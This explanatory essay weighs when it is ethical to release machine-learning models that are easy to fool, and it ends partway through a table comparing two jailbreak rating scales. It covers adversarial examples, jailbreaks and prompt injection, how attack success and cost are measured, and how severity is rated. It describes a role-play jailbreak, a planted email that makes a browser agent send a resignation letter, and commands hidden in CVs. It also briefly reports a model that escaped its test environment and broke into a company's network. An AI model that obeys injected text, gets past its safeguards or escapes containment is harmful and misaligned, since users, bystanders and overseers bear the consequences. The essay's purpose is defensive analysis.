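# When it is ethical to deploy machine-learning models known to be easily fooled

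## What makes a model easy to fool, and why it may be released anyway

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models filter spam, read road signs, match faces and answer questions. Some, known as agents, also click and type in a browser on a person's behalf. An attacker can make nearly all of these models fail by choosing the right input. A model counts as easily fooled when a person of moderate skill and budget can find such inputs. Developers know this and release the models anyway. The ethical question is when they are right to do so.

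Five parties have a stake in the decision to release a model that is easy to fool. The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use. OpenAI is both for its own browser, while a recruitment firm that buys a model to sort CVs is only a deployer. The user works with the system, a bystander may be harmed by its mistakes without using it, and the attacker chooses inputs to fool it.

### Three ways to fool a model

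An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it. *Breaking Your Neural Network with Adversarial Examples* (Song, 2020) gives an example in which changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign makes a neural network (a model made of layers of simple numerical units) label it a 120 km/h sign with 99.9% confidence. The attacker doesn't need an account, only a way to change the model's input. If the model steers a car, the people at risk include pedestrians, who, unlike the passengers, did not choose to rely on it. Song also lists face recognition as a target, where the harm may fall on someone who is impersonated and has never heard of the system.

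A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its developer's safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes a user who gets round an assistant's refusal to give instructions for malware by recasting the request as role-play. The user is the attacker here, and the victim is whoever later receives the malware. That person is almost always a bystander, so the user's acceptance of the terms of service hardly matters. Many jailbreaks hurt nobody, because a web search would have given the same answer. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

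In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that a model reads while doing a task, and the model follows them against its user's interest. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports a demonstration against the company's own browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. In a case like this, the attacker is a stranger who never uses the system directly, and the victim is the user, who chose the product but hardly agreed to let a stranger influence it. An attack can also harm people who didn't choose the product. If a candidate hides a command in a CV and the screening model obeys it, the other applicants are put at a disadvantage.

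### Average error and worst-case error

How much ordinary mistakes matter depends on how often they happen. A model that gets 99.9% of normal inputs right makes about a thousand mistakes per million inputs, and these affect people more or less at random. An attacker, however, needs only one input that fails. If that input keeps working, the attacker can use it again, or use it on every copy of the model.

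Two quantities keep these things apart. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to an input $x$ and $y(x)$ for the right answer. The average error is the chance of a mistake on an input drawn from ordinary use:

$$\Pr_x[f(x) \neq y(x)]$$

Now let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs that an attacker could put in place of $x$, including $x$ itself. The worst-case error is the chance that this set contains at least one input on which the model fails:

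$$\Pr_x[\text{there is an } x' \in A(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y(x')]$$

The worst-case error is never lower than the average error, and it can be much higher. A model with an average error of 0.1% has a worst-case error of 100% if an attacker can make the model fail on every ordinary input by changing it slightly.

People had studied attacks on learned models since at least 2004, but the work on neural networks starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name. In one experiment, small networks trained to read handwritten digits coped fairly well with random noise but not at all with changes chosen to mislead them. One network misread 2% of the unaltered test images. Random noise spread over the same images raised its error rate to 2.2%, while changes of about the same size, chosen for that network, raised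 it to 100%. Even under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly make out the digits, accuracy was still about half.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed at how a network could do well on its test and still have this flaw. The inputs it fails on might be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test case, as the rational numbers lie close to every point on a line. The researchers said they did not understand how often such inputs occur. If the guess is roughly right, a good score on ordinary data is very weak evidence that a model is safe from attack.

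That definition depends heavily on the set $A(x)$, which laboratory studies have often specified wrongly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that the attackers who matter usually cannot edit the pixels a model receives. They have to make a physical object or project an image onto the road, which costs more and works less reliably. This makes the reachable set smaller than the digit experiment suggests. The set is also larger in one respect, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes too small to see. Clearly visible projections of stop signs and lane markings have made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane.

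For language models, the set of inputs an attacker can use is vast. A jailbreaker can type anything, and trying again may work because the same model can answer similar prompts differently. An agent with a browser reads emails, calendar invitations, shared files and arbitrary web pages, all of which strangers can write. OpenAI calls this attack surface "effectively unbounded".

### Why nobody has a complete repair

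Image classifiers are easy to fool partly because training sets the boundaries between categories from examples, and leaves those boundaries odd where there were no examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny change to a picture could change its label, contrary to what they and most people had assumed. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. They also computed, for each layer of a well-known 2012 image classifier, a ceiling on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The ceilings for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, leaving aside the normalisation steps, is roughly 790,000. That is far too high to rule out adversarial examples, as a low enough ceiling would, though a high ceiling doesn't prove that they exist.

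A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are easily fooled because they behave too much like linear functions, rather than because their boundaries are strange. A linear function adds up small contributions, so thousands of changes too slight to notice can together change the output a lot. Under either explanation, the problem is not just the result of one bad training run. Szegedy and colleagues took the images that fooled one digit network, enlarged the changes somewhat and gave them to a second network trained on entirely different images. The second network misread 43% of them, compared with 2.7% when the changes were random noise of the same size.

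Developers train models on adversarial examples, which helps but doesn't solve the problem, because attackers read the defence papers too. Evtimov and colleagues point out that people who knew how a defence worked have repeatedly broken defences with high benchmark scores, since the benchmarks don't test against attackers who adapt. After more than a decade of published attacks and defences, theorists are still trying to explain why small changes to an input can fool a model, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states its thesis in its title.

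Prompt injection has a different cause. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains it by comparison with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database does not run data as a command, and the attack is now rare on websites. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some passages as data or train the model to give them less weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not build the separation into the model. A list of banned phrases is not enough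 either, because an attacker can always find another wording.

Developers can always tighten a model's filters against jailbreaks, but the main obstacle is that tighter filters also block harmless requests. The problem is clearest in security work, where a defender and an intruder may type identical words when scanning a program for flaws. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, observed in July 2026 that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a filter has little information about either. The company therefore sets its filters to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this margin is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, and that a new filter, added to stop one reported jailbreak, flags more harmless requests during routine coding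 and debugging.

No one knows how to build a model that is both fully robust and useful. Full robustness alone is easy. If a network gives every picture the same label, no alteration to a picture can change the label, and nobody can jailbreak a chatbot that refuses everything.

### What the developers admit

Developers now say much of this themselves. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Anthropic said in January 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences, and in June that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

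A company benefits from such statements because they make it harder to blame for failing to fix the problem. But people with less to gain agree. David C's post says that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers consistently get round the safeguards of the leading models, though a company can usually fix a particular jailbreak once it hears of one. Fortune (2025) reports a similar warning about AI browsers in general from Brave, which makes a competing browser. These are judgements from experience, not proofs, and a better architecture might one day overturn them, but someone deciding on a release this year has to work with the models that exist.

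The Decoder, a technology news site, fairly objects that OpenAI's comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to spot a scam, but only the developer can change how the agent treats a hidden command. Anthropic compares a model's weaknesses to the flaws found in all ordinary software, but admits that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

### Two rules that fail

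A rule against releasing any model that an attacker can fool would, on present knowledge, bar nearly every model in use, including many that do obvious good. A spam filter that spammers sometimes beat still leaves people with less spam than no filter. Conventional security has no such rule either. Evtimov and colleagues describe its aim as making an attack take more money or effort than it is worth, because perfect security is usually out of reach.

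The fact that all models can be fooled is not a reason to release a particular model. The same argument would justify releasing a model that an amateur can fool with little effort as well as one that takes an expert months to fool.

Some models are harder to fool than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. The harm from fooling a model also varies, and it can depend more on what the model has access to than on the model itself. A fooled chatbot with no tools produces bad text, while the same model with access to someone's accounts can forward private emails or empty a bank balance. For this reason, The Decoder doubts that anyone can yet justify using agents for banking.

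The case for deploying an easily fooled model depends partly on what attackers and users could use instead. A jailbreak adds little if an attacker could get the same help from tools already on the internet. The case is also weaker if a conventional program or a human clerk could do the user's job without the same weakness. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

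Developers can also be candid about a model's weaknesses. OpenAI advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of sites it does not need and to read its confirmation requests carefully. This advice is useful to users who have seen it, but it does not help the applicant whose rival hid a command in a CV, or the pedestrian at the junction.

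## Measuring how easily a model is fooled

Testers measure how easily a language model is fooled by attacking it and counting how often they succeed. They can't measure its worst-case error directly, because that would mean trying every input an attacker could type. Their success rate is a lower bound on that error, since a better attacker might succeed more often. Testers can report how often a single attempt works, how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, or how much money or expert time it takes to break the safeguards. A model can look strong on one of these measures and weak on another.

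### One attempt and many attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed under stated conditions. If 10 attempts in 1,000 work, the rate is 1%. That sounds low, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of fooling the model, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1% per attempt, the chance for 300 attempts drops to 26%, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts still has a 95% chance.

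Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a tester makes 100 harmful requests ten times each and gets 100 successes in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 10%. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would get answers to about 65 of the requests within ten tries. But the model might always answer ten of the requests and never answer the other 90, in which case the rate would still be 10% but repeating a request would not help the attacker.

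An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, but developers can reduce that chance by monitoring accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reviewing accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help and suspending or banning some of them, so an attacker may not get 300 attempts on one account.

Testers also need to know how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, compares a model's safety rating in normal use with its score under jailbreak attack, and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. A drop is expected, because people design jailbreaks to lower that score, but it means that a rating based only on ordinary prompts overstated how safe each model was under attack.

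A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. If one model's score falls from 95 to 85 under attack and another's falls from 60 to 55, the second has the smaller gap but is much less safe. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs both scores, not just the difference.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Someone who has a universal jailbreak doesn't need hundreds of attempts for each request, so the relevant measure is the cost of finding one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the FAR.AI ranking, estimated this cost for four leading models. The tests took place in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026.

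The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half ask for technical details with little innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. The team also prepared 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known components. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) chose the other 500. The team used the same attacks on every model and did not adjust them in response to a model's answers.

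Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for any domain where it worked on at least half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again kept those that worked on at least half, and then tested these on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

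The results of Timm and colleagues split the four models into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search | Estimated cost of a first jailbreak, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
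| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in all five |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in all five |

The two cost columns answer different questions. The average divides what the researchers spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and can stop there. For such an attacker the researchers estimated, roughly,

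$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attacks tried} \times \text{attempts per attack}$$

They assumed the attacker screens each attack on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. They also corrected for near-duplicates. Ten jailbreaks that use the same trick are harder to come across than ten unrelated ones, because a search that misses the trick finds none of them.

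The estimated price of a jailbreak depends heavily on the choice of method. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average cost of $24, but estimates $206 for an attacker who screens first and stops at one success, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The ranking of the models deserves more trust than any of the dollar amounts, because it stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions. All the amounts assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, but once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, the next attacker may pay nothing to find it.

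The counts for the weaker models are probably too low, because three automated checks had to agree before an answer counted as a success. When the researchers compared these checks with human judgements on 600 answers, the checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If such misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros, because the human check included 100 answers each from two earlier models by Anthropic and OpenAI and found no real jailbreaks among them.

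An overall price can also hide differences between domains. FAR.AI claims in its announcement that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but the paper reports no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology among the expert-chosen attacks. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A developer who tested only biology would have concluded that the safeguards had improved.

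### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues also propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a developer meets if its deployed safeguards stop every known or easily discovered version of these common attacks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it.

The argument for the standard rests on what competitors already do. Timm and colleagues point out that Anthropic deployed a model with layered safeguards in May 2025, that OpenAI did the same in July, and that the methods are publicly described. A developer whose model fails can't fairly say that nobody knew how to prevent it. Failure is therefore strong evidence against releasing a model, at least one capable enough to give dangerous help. Passing proves much less, since a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, as the researchers say.

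Another gap in the standard is that it lists attacks that must fail but doesn't limit how many harmless requests a developer may block, so a chatbot that refuses everything would pass. This is a practical concern with the two models that did best. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar problem with Fable 5.

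### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI tested models with fixed attacks, which the researchers chose in advance and did not revise. They left out adaptive attacks, which search a live model for weaknesses, because running that search for every combination of attack and request would have been far too expensive. Leaving them out matters most for the models with the best scores, because adaptive attacks tend to keep working where fixed ones no longer do.

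GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 fixed attacks, but the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got past its safeguards. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in each of several rounds of attacks, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks worked in long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

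AISI made these findings before the model's release, and OpenAI published them in its system card of 9 July 2026. OpenAI wrote that, by launch, it had worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI lists no post about the findings on its blog, so the account comes from the developer. Here that is a fairly good reason to believe it, because a company gains little by exaggerating how easily others broke its safeguards.

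The two results are not fully comparable. FAR.AI tested the model in the week after the system card appeared, when OpenAI had worked on the weaknesses AISI found. AISI also had help that a criminal would lack. It could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of the rules and watch in real time how the filters labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably have needed longer. FAR.AI tested only chat, while AISI also tested long tasks in which the model works as an agent. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so the fixes don't show that the problem is solved.

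GPT-5.5, the previous model, shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. When FAR.AI ran its fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, it found no universal jailbreak.

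Both kinds of result can be right. FAR.AI showed that common attacks, in the combinations it tried, do not reliably work on OpenAI's models, which is useful to know because many attackers will try nothing else. AISI showed that a skilled team that keeps revising its attacks can succeed.

A fixed test also loses value once a developer has prepared for it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% using the same jailbreak and 83.6% without one, so the safeguards were already stopping most of the attack. After OpenAI strengthened them, the jailbreak's 10% success rate fell to 0%. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this attack, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards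 would stop a new one.

The result of an adaptive test depends on who attacks, for how long and with what access, so two companies that hire different testers can't easily compare their models. According to MLCommons, informal collections of jailbreaks have a related problem, because different organisations test against different attacks and none of them can easily justify its coverage to an auditor. Fixed tests are better for comparing models because every model faces the same attacks, but an adaptive test is more useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release, since it comes closer to what an attacker will do.

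Adaptive testing doesn't always need a person to write each attack. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues list it among the methods they left out. A model that can be broken for a low price in a fixed test is easy to break, but one with a high price might still be easy to break with a better method.

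### How long an expert needs

Testers who adapt their attacks can report how long they took to fool a model, and models have improved on this measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Experts took 40 times longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. Davies gives the times as about ten minutes and seven hours in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work.

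Even after the fortyfold increase, seven hours is only one working day. That may well be enough to deter someone acting on impulse, but it is little work for a criminal group or a hostile state. AISI also still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

AISI also reports that the time needed to fool a model has risen only for certain models and certain kinds of harmful request. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise as a change "between model generations", but the comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse. Developers put the most work into preventing the harms they fear most, so a long time for biology requests is weak evidence of a long time for fraud or harassment.

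In AISI's 2026 tests, fooling a model also took hours. It took six hours for GPT-5.5 and often happened "within hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used cyber requests and testers with unusual access, so the results can't simply extend the biological comparison, but they show no sign of a second fortyfold increase.

Expert time is still the most useful of these measures for a release decision, provided that the report describes the experts. Ten hours is a better sign if the testers have broken the developer's last five models than if they have never seen the safeguards before. The testers' access matters too. Testers who can watch the filters work should find weaknesses sooner, so a developer who gives them that view will report a shorter time than one who doesn't. That shorter time shouldn't be held against the more open developer.

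### What a clean test shows

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. This doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 attempts to fool a model all fail, the success rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If attackers around the world make a million attempts, about 3,000 will succeed on average.

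Even this bound holds only for attacks like those in the test. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. Both sets came from the same stock of ingredients, but the red-teamer knew which combinations tended to work. Few serious attackers pick at random, so even if 1,000 random attacks had all failed, the 0.3% bound would not have applied to most of them.

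The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models comes from the same rule. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, so they calculated how rare one could be and what an attacker would then have to spend to find it by their method. They report the same $14,200 wherever they found none, including for Grok 4.5 in biology. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of how far the researchers searched than to the price of breaking Fable 5, and we can't use it to tell which of these models is stronger.

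Their random search also tried only 1,000 of the more than 100 million combinations their ingredients allow. Even if those 1,000 were drawn evenly from the whole set and none worked, about 300,000 others still could. An attacker choosing at random would then need a few hundred tries on average to find one, and an attacker who learns from earlier tries might need fewer.

More attempts of the same kind tighten the bound, to 0.03% after 10,000 attempts that all fail, but they don't cover attacks that the test left out. After a clean result from a fixed test, a developer will usually learn more by asking skilled people to break the model than by repeating the test ten times.

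### What a test report must state

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether a model's safeguards work or to compare them with another model's. Until there is one, a test report needs to give enough detail for readers to judge the result themselves. To support a release decision, it must state:

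- Which version of the model the testers attacked, with what settings, and whether the production safeguards were switched on. OpenAI runs one of its jailbreak tests on the model without them, which measures a single layer of protection and not the finished product.
- What counted as a success, who or what judged the answers, and how often the judge was wrong.
- How many requests and attempts there were, how many tries each request got, and the range of success rates that fits the result.
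- Who the attackers were, what they could see, how much time and money they spent, and whether they could revise their attacks.
- Which harms, languages, tools and types of attack the test left out.
- How the same system behaved without an attack, including how many harmless requests it refused.
- What the developer changed after the test, and whether anyone attacked the final version again.

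## Estimating the harm a fooled model can do

A developer who knows how often an attack succeeds still doesn't know how much harm it will do. The harm also depends on how many people attack, what each success costs the victim, and how much damage the same attackers would have done without the model. For any one month,

$$\text{added harm} = N \times p \times h - B$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the share that succeed, $h$ is the average harm per success, and $B$ is the harm the same attackers would have done that month without the model.

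Tests estimate only $p$, and only for attackers who resemble the testers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that measuring what a model can do is not enough to assess cyber misuse, and that evaluators should either study the model's effects in the real world or admit the limits of their methods.

The size of $B$ depends on the kind of attack. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get malware could often have found similar malware elsewhere, so $B$ may cancel most of the harm. With prompt injection, by contrast, a command hidden in a web page does nothing to a person who reads the page herself, so $B$ includes only what the attacker would have stolen by other means, such as phishing emails.

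### An invented browser assistant

In this hypothetical example, a browser assistant has 10 million sessions a month, and $B$ is set to zero for now. At first, one session in 10,000 reaches a hostile page, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the user $2,000. After attackers adapt, one session in 100 reaches a hostile page, and 20% of attacks succeed.

| | At first | After attackers adapt |
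|---|---|---|
| Sessions that meet a hostile page | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 20,000 |
| Monthly loss | $20,000 | $40 million |
| Loss per session | $0.002 | $4 |

The loss grows two-thousandfold, from $0.002 to $4 a session, although the developer has changed nothing. Almost any benefit outweighs a loss of $0.002. But a user whose time is worth $24 an hour values ten minutes at $4, so an assistant that saves her less than ten minutes a session now does more harm than good. A realistic $B$ would make little difference. If the attackers would otherwise have taken $10 million by phishing, the assistant still adds $30 million in losses.

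The losses averaged $2,000 but may have been very unequal. If one company lost $20 million and the other 19,999 victims lost $1,000 each, the average would still be about $2,000. A developer who saw only the small losses would estimate about half the real total.

The success rates in the example are invented, but they are not far from measured ones. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tested how often hidden instructions took control of various models within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the 15 attacks were independent, which is doubtful, these figures would mean about 0.16% and 17% per attack. With 100,000 hostile sessions a month, users of the invented assistant would lose about $310,000 a month if it ran on the Google model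 and about $35 million if it ran on Nvidia's.

### Why past attack rates mislead

It is tempting to take $N$ from last year's records. That would work if attacks arrived like hailstorms, at a rate that had nothing to do with the model. But most thieves attack when it pays. If $g$ is what the attacker gains from a success and $c$ is the cost of one attempt, an attack pays when

$$p \times g > c$$

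Suppose the attacker keeps $500 of every $2,000 stolen and spends $10 to bring one session to a hostile page. At a 1% success rate, he takes in an average of $5 per attempt and loses money. At 20%, he takes in $100, a profit of $90. He breaks even at 2%. Below that rate there may be hardly any attacks, and the product will look safe to a developer who checks the records. Once somebody finds a method that works 3% of the time, the attack becomes profitable for every thief who hears of it.

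A year without attacks therefore suggests that attacking was not worthwhile that year, or that nobody had noticed it was. It does not indicate what will happen once the method improves or the assistant gains access to more valuable accounts.

The number of users matters too, because an attacker can use one method on many people. An attack that costs $100,000 to develop costs $100 per session if it reaches 1,000 sessions, but only $1 if it reaches 100,000. Attackers may ignore a product with few users for this reason alone, so a low attack rate in a small trial doesn't predict the rate after a worldwide release.

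The same reasoning can help the defender. Cutting the success rate from 20% to 10% halves the loss at best, because the attack is still very profitable, but cutting it from 3% to 1% takes the attack below break-even and may end most attacks. Making attacks unprofitable is the aim that Evtimov and colleagues ascribe to conventional security. It does not work on attackers who aren't after money, such as a jealous former partner or a hostile government, because they may keep attacking at a loss.

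For the invented assistant, the estimate would range from $20,000 to $40 million a month, which is too wide to be very useful. Most of the width comes from the share of sessions that meet a hostile page, which differs a hundredfold between the two cases, while the success rate differs twentyfold. The developer would therefore learn more by measuring how often its users meet hostile pages than by measuring the success rate more precisely. It should also update the estimate as reports come in rather than wait for the annual review.

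### Attacks on record

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive cyber operations. This shows that such attacks happen, but not how often.

Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes larger attacks in which AI did most of the work. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. These cases suggest that $h$ can be very large when a model has tools and a capable operator. They are weaker evidence of how often attackers fool models, because an attacker can instead choose a model with few safeguards.

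Booz Allen's cases also include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model escaped its test environment and broke into the company's network on its own. No outsider had fooled it, so the break-in doesn't belong in a count of successful jailbreaks, but it shows what an attacker might gain by taking control of such a model. Because Booz Allen sells cyber defence and concludes that the United States urgently needs more of it, its cases are probably the most alarming ones it could find rather than a fair sample.

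Demonstrations are even less useful for estimating $N$. The resignation letter that OpenAI's browser agent sent proves that an attack can work, but not that anyone outside the laboratory has tried it.

Counts of real incidents are almost certainly too low, because many of the people involved have no reason to report an incident or no way of knowing it happened. A user whose assistant is tricked into sending away her money may see only a payment that the assistant made. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware won't tell the developer, and the person who later receives the malware can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. A developer's monitoring catches some attacks, but an attack that also fools the monitoring goes uncounted.

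For many models, the expected harm from attacks is probably close to zero. Nobody profits from making a plant-identification app mistake a nettle for mint, and the person who chooses the photograph usually wants the right answer. Making such an app robust would cost money and might reduce accuracy, all to stop an attack no one has a motive to carry out. Where there is a motive, a fix outside the model may still be cheaper. A bank that requires a second person to approve large transfers is protected even if the model that drafts them is still easy to fool.

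### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Developers have begun to rate jailbreaks by severity instead of estimating the loss in dollars. In July 2026, after a dispute with the American government over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to give developers and governments common terms for the risk. Anthropic modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

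An assessor using Anthropic's scale starts with capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If the gain scores zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor also scores the jailbreak for breadth (how many different tasks it works on), ease of weaponization (how little effort and skill turning the technique into an attack takes) and discoverability (how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique). The total of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical).

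The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is a single very dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow and unreliable. Another is a weakness that the developer can't fix soon. This rule helps prevent assessors from underrating a jailbreak, but it also means they can't correct the level when the points put it too high.

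It may seem odd to add the scores, since the harm formula multiplies. But Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the levels behave roughly like logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying:

$$\log(N \times p \times h) = \log N + \log p + \log h$$

The axes match the formula only loosely. Discoverability and ease of weaponization affect how many people attack and how often they succeed, breadth affects how much they can attempt, and capability gain is a proxy for the harm per success beyond what other tools would have allowed. A gain of zero needs its own rule because zero has no logarithm. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability adds no harm, however widely known it is.

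*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection exercise of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The severity of a jailbreak depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the jailbreak adds no capability, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

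In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two proposals strikingly similar, while noting that nobody has confirmed whether Anthropic helped to write the second. The four axes are nearly the same, but the Forum scores each from 0 to 3 and defines the ends of the scale differently:

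| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: no more than existing tools offer. 4: expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0: no more than existing tools offer. 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0: works on a single vulnerability | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
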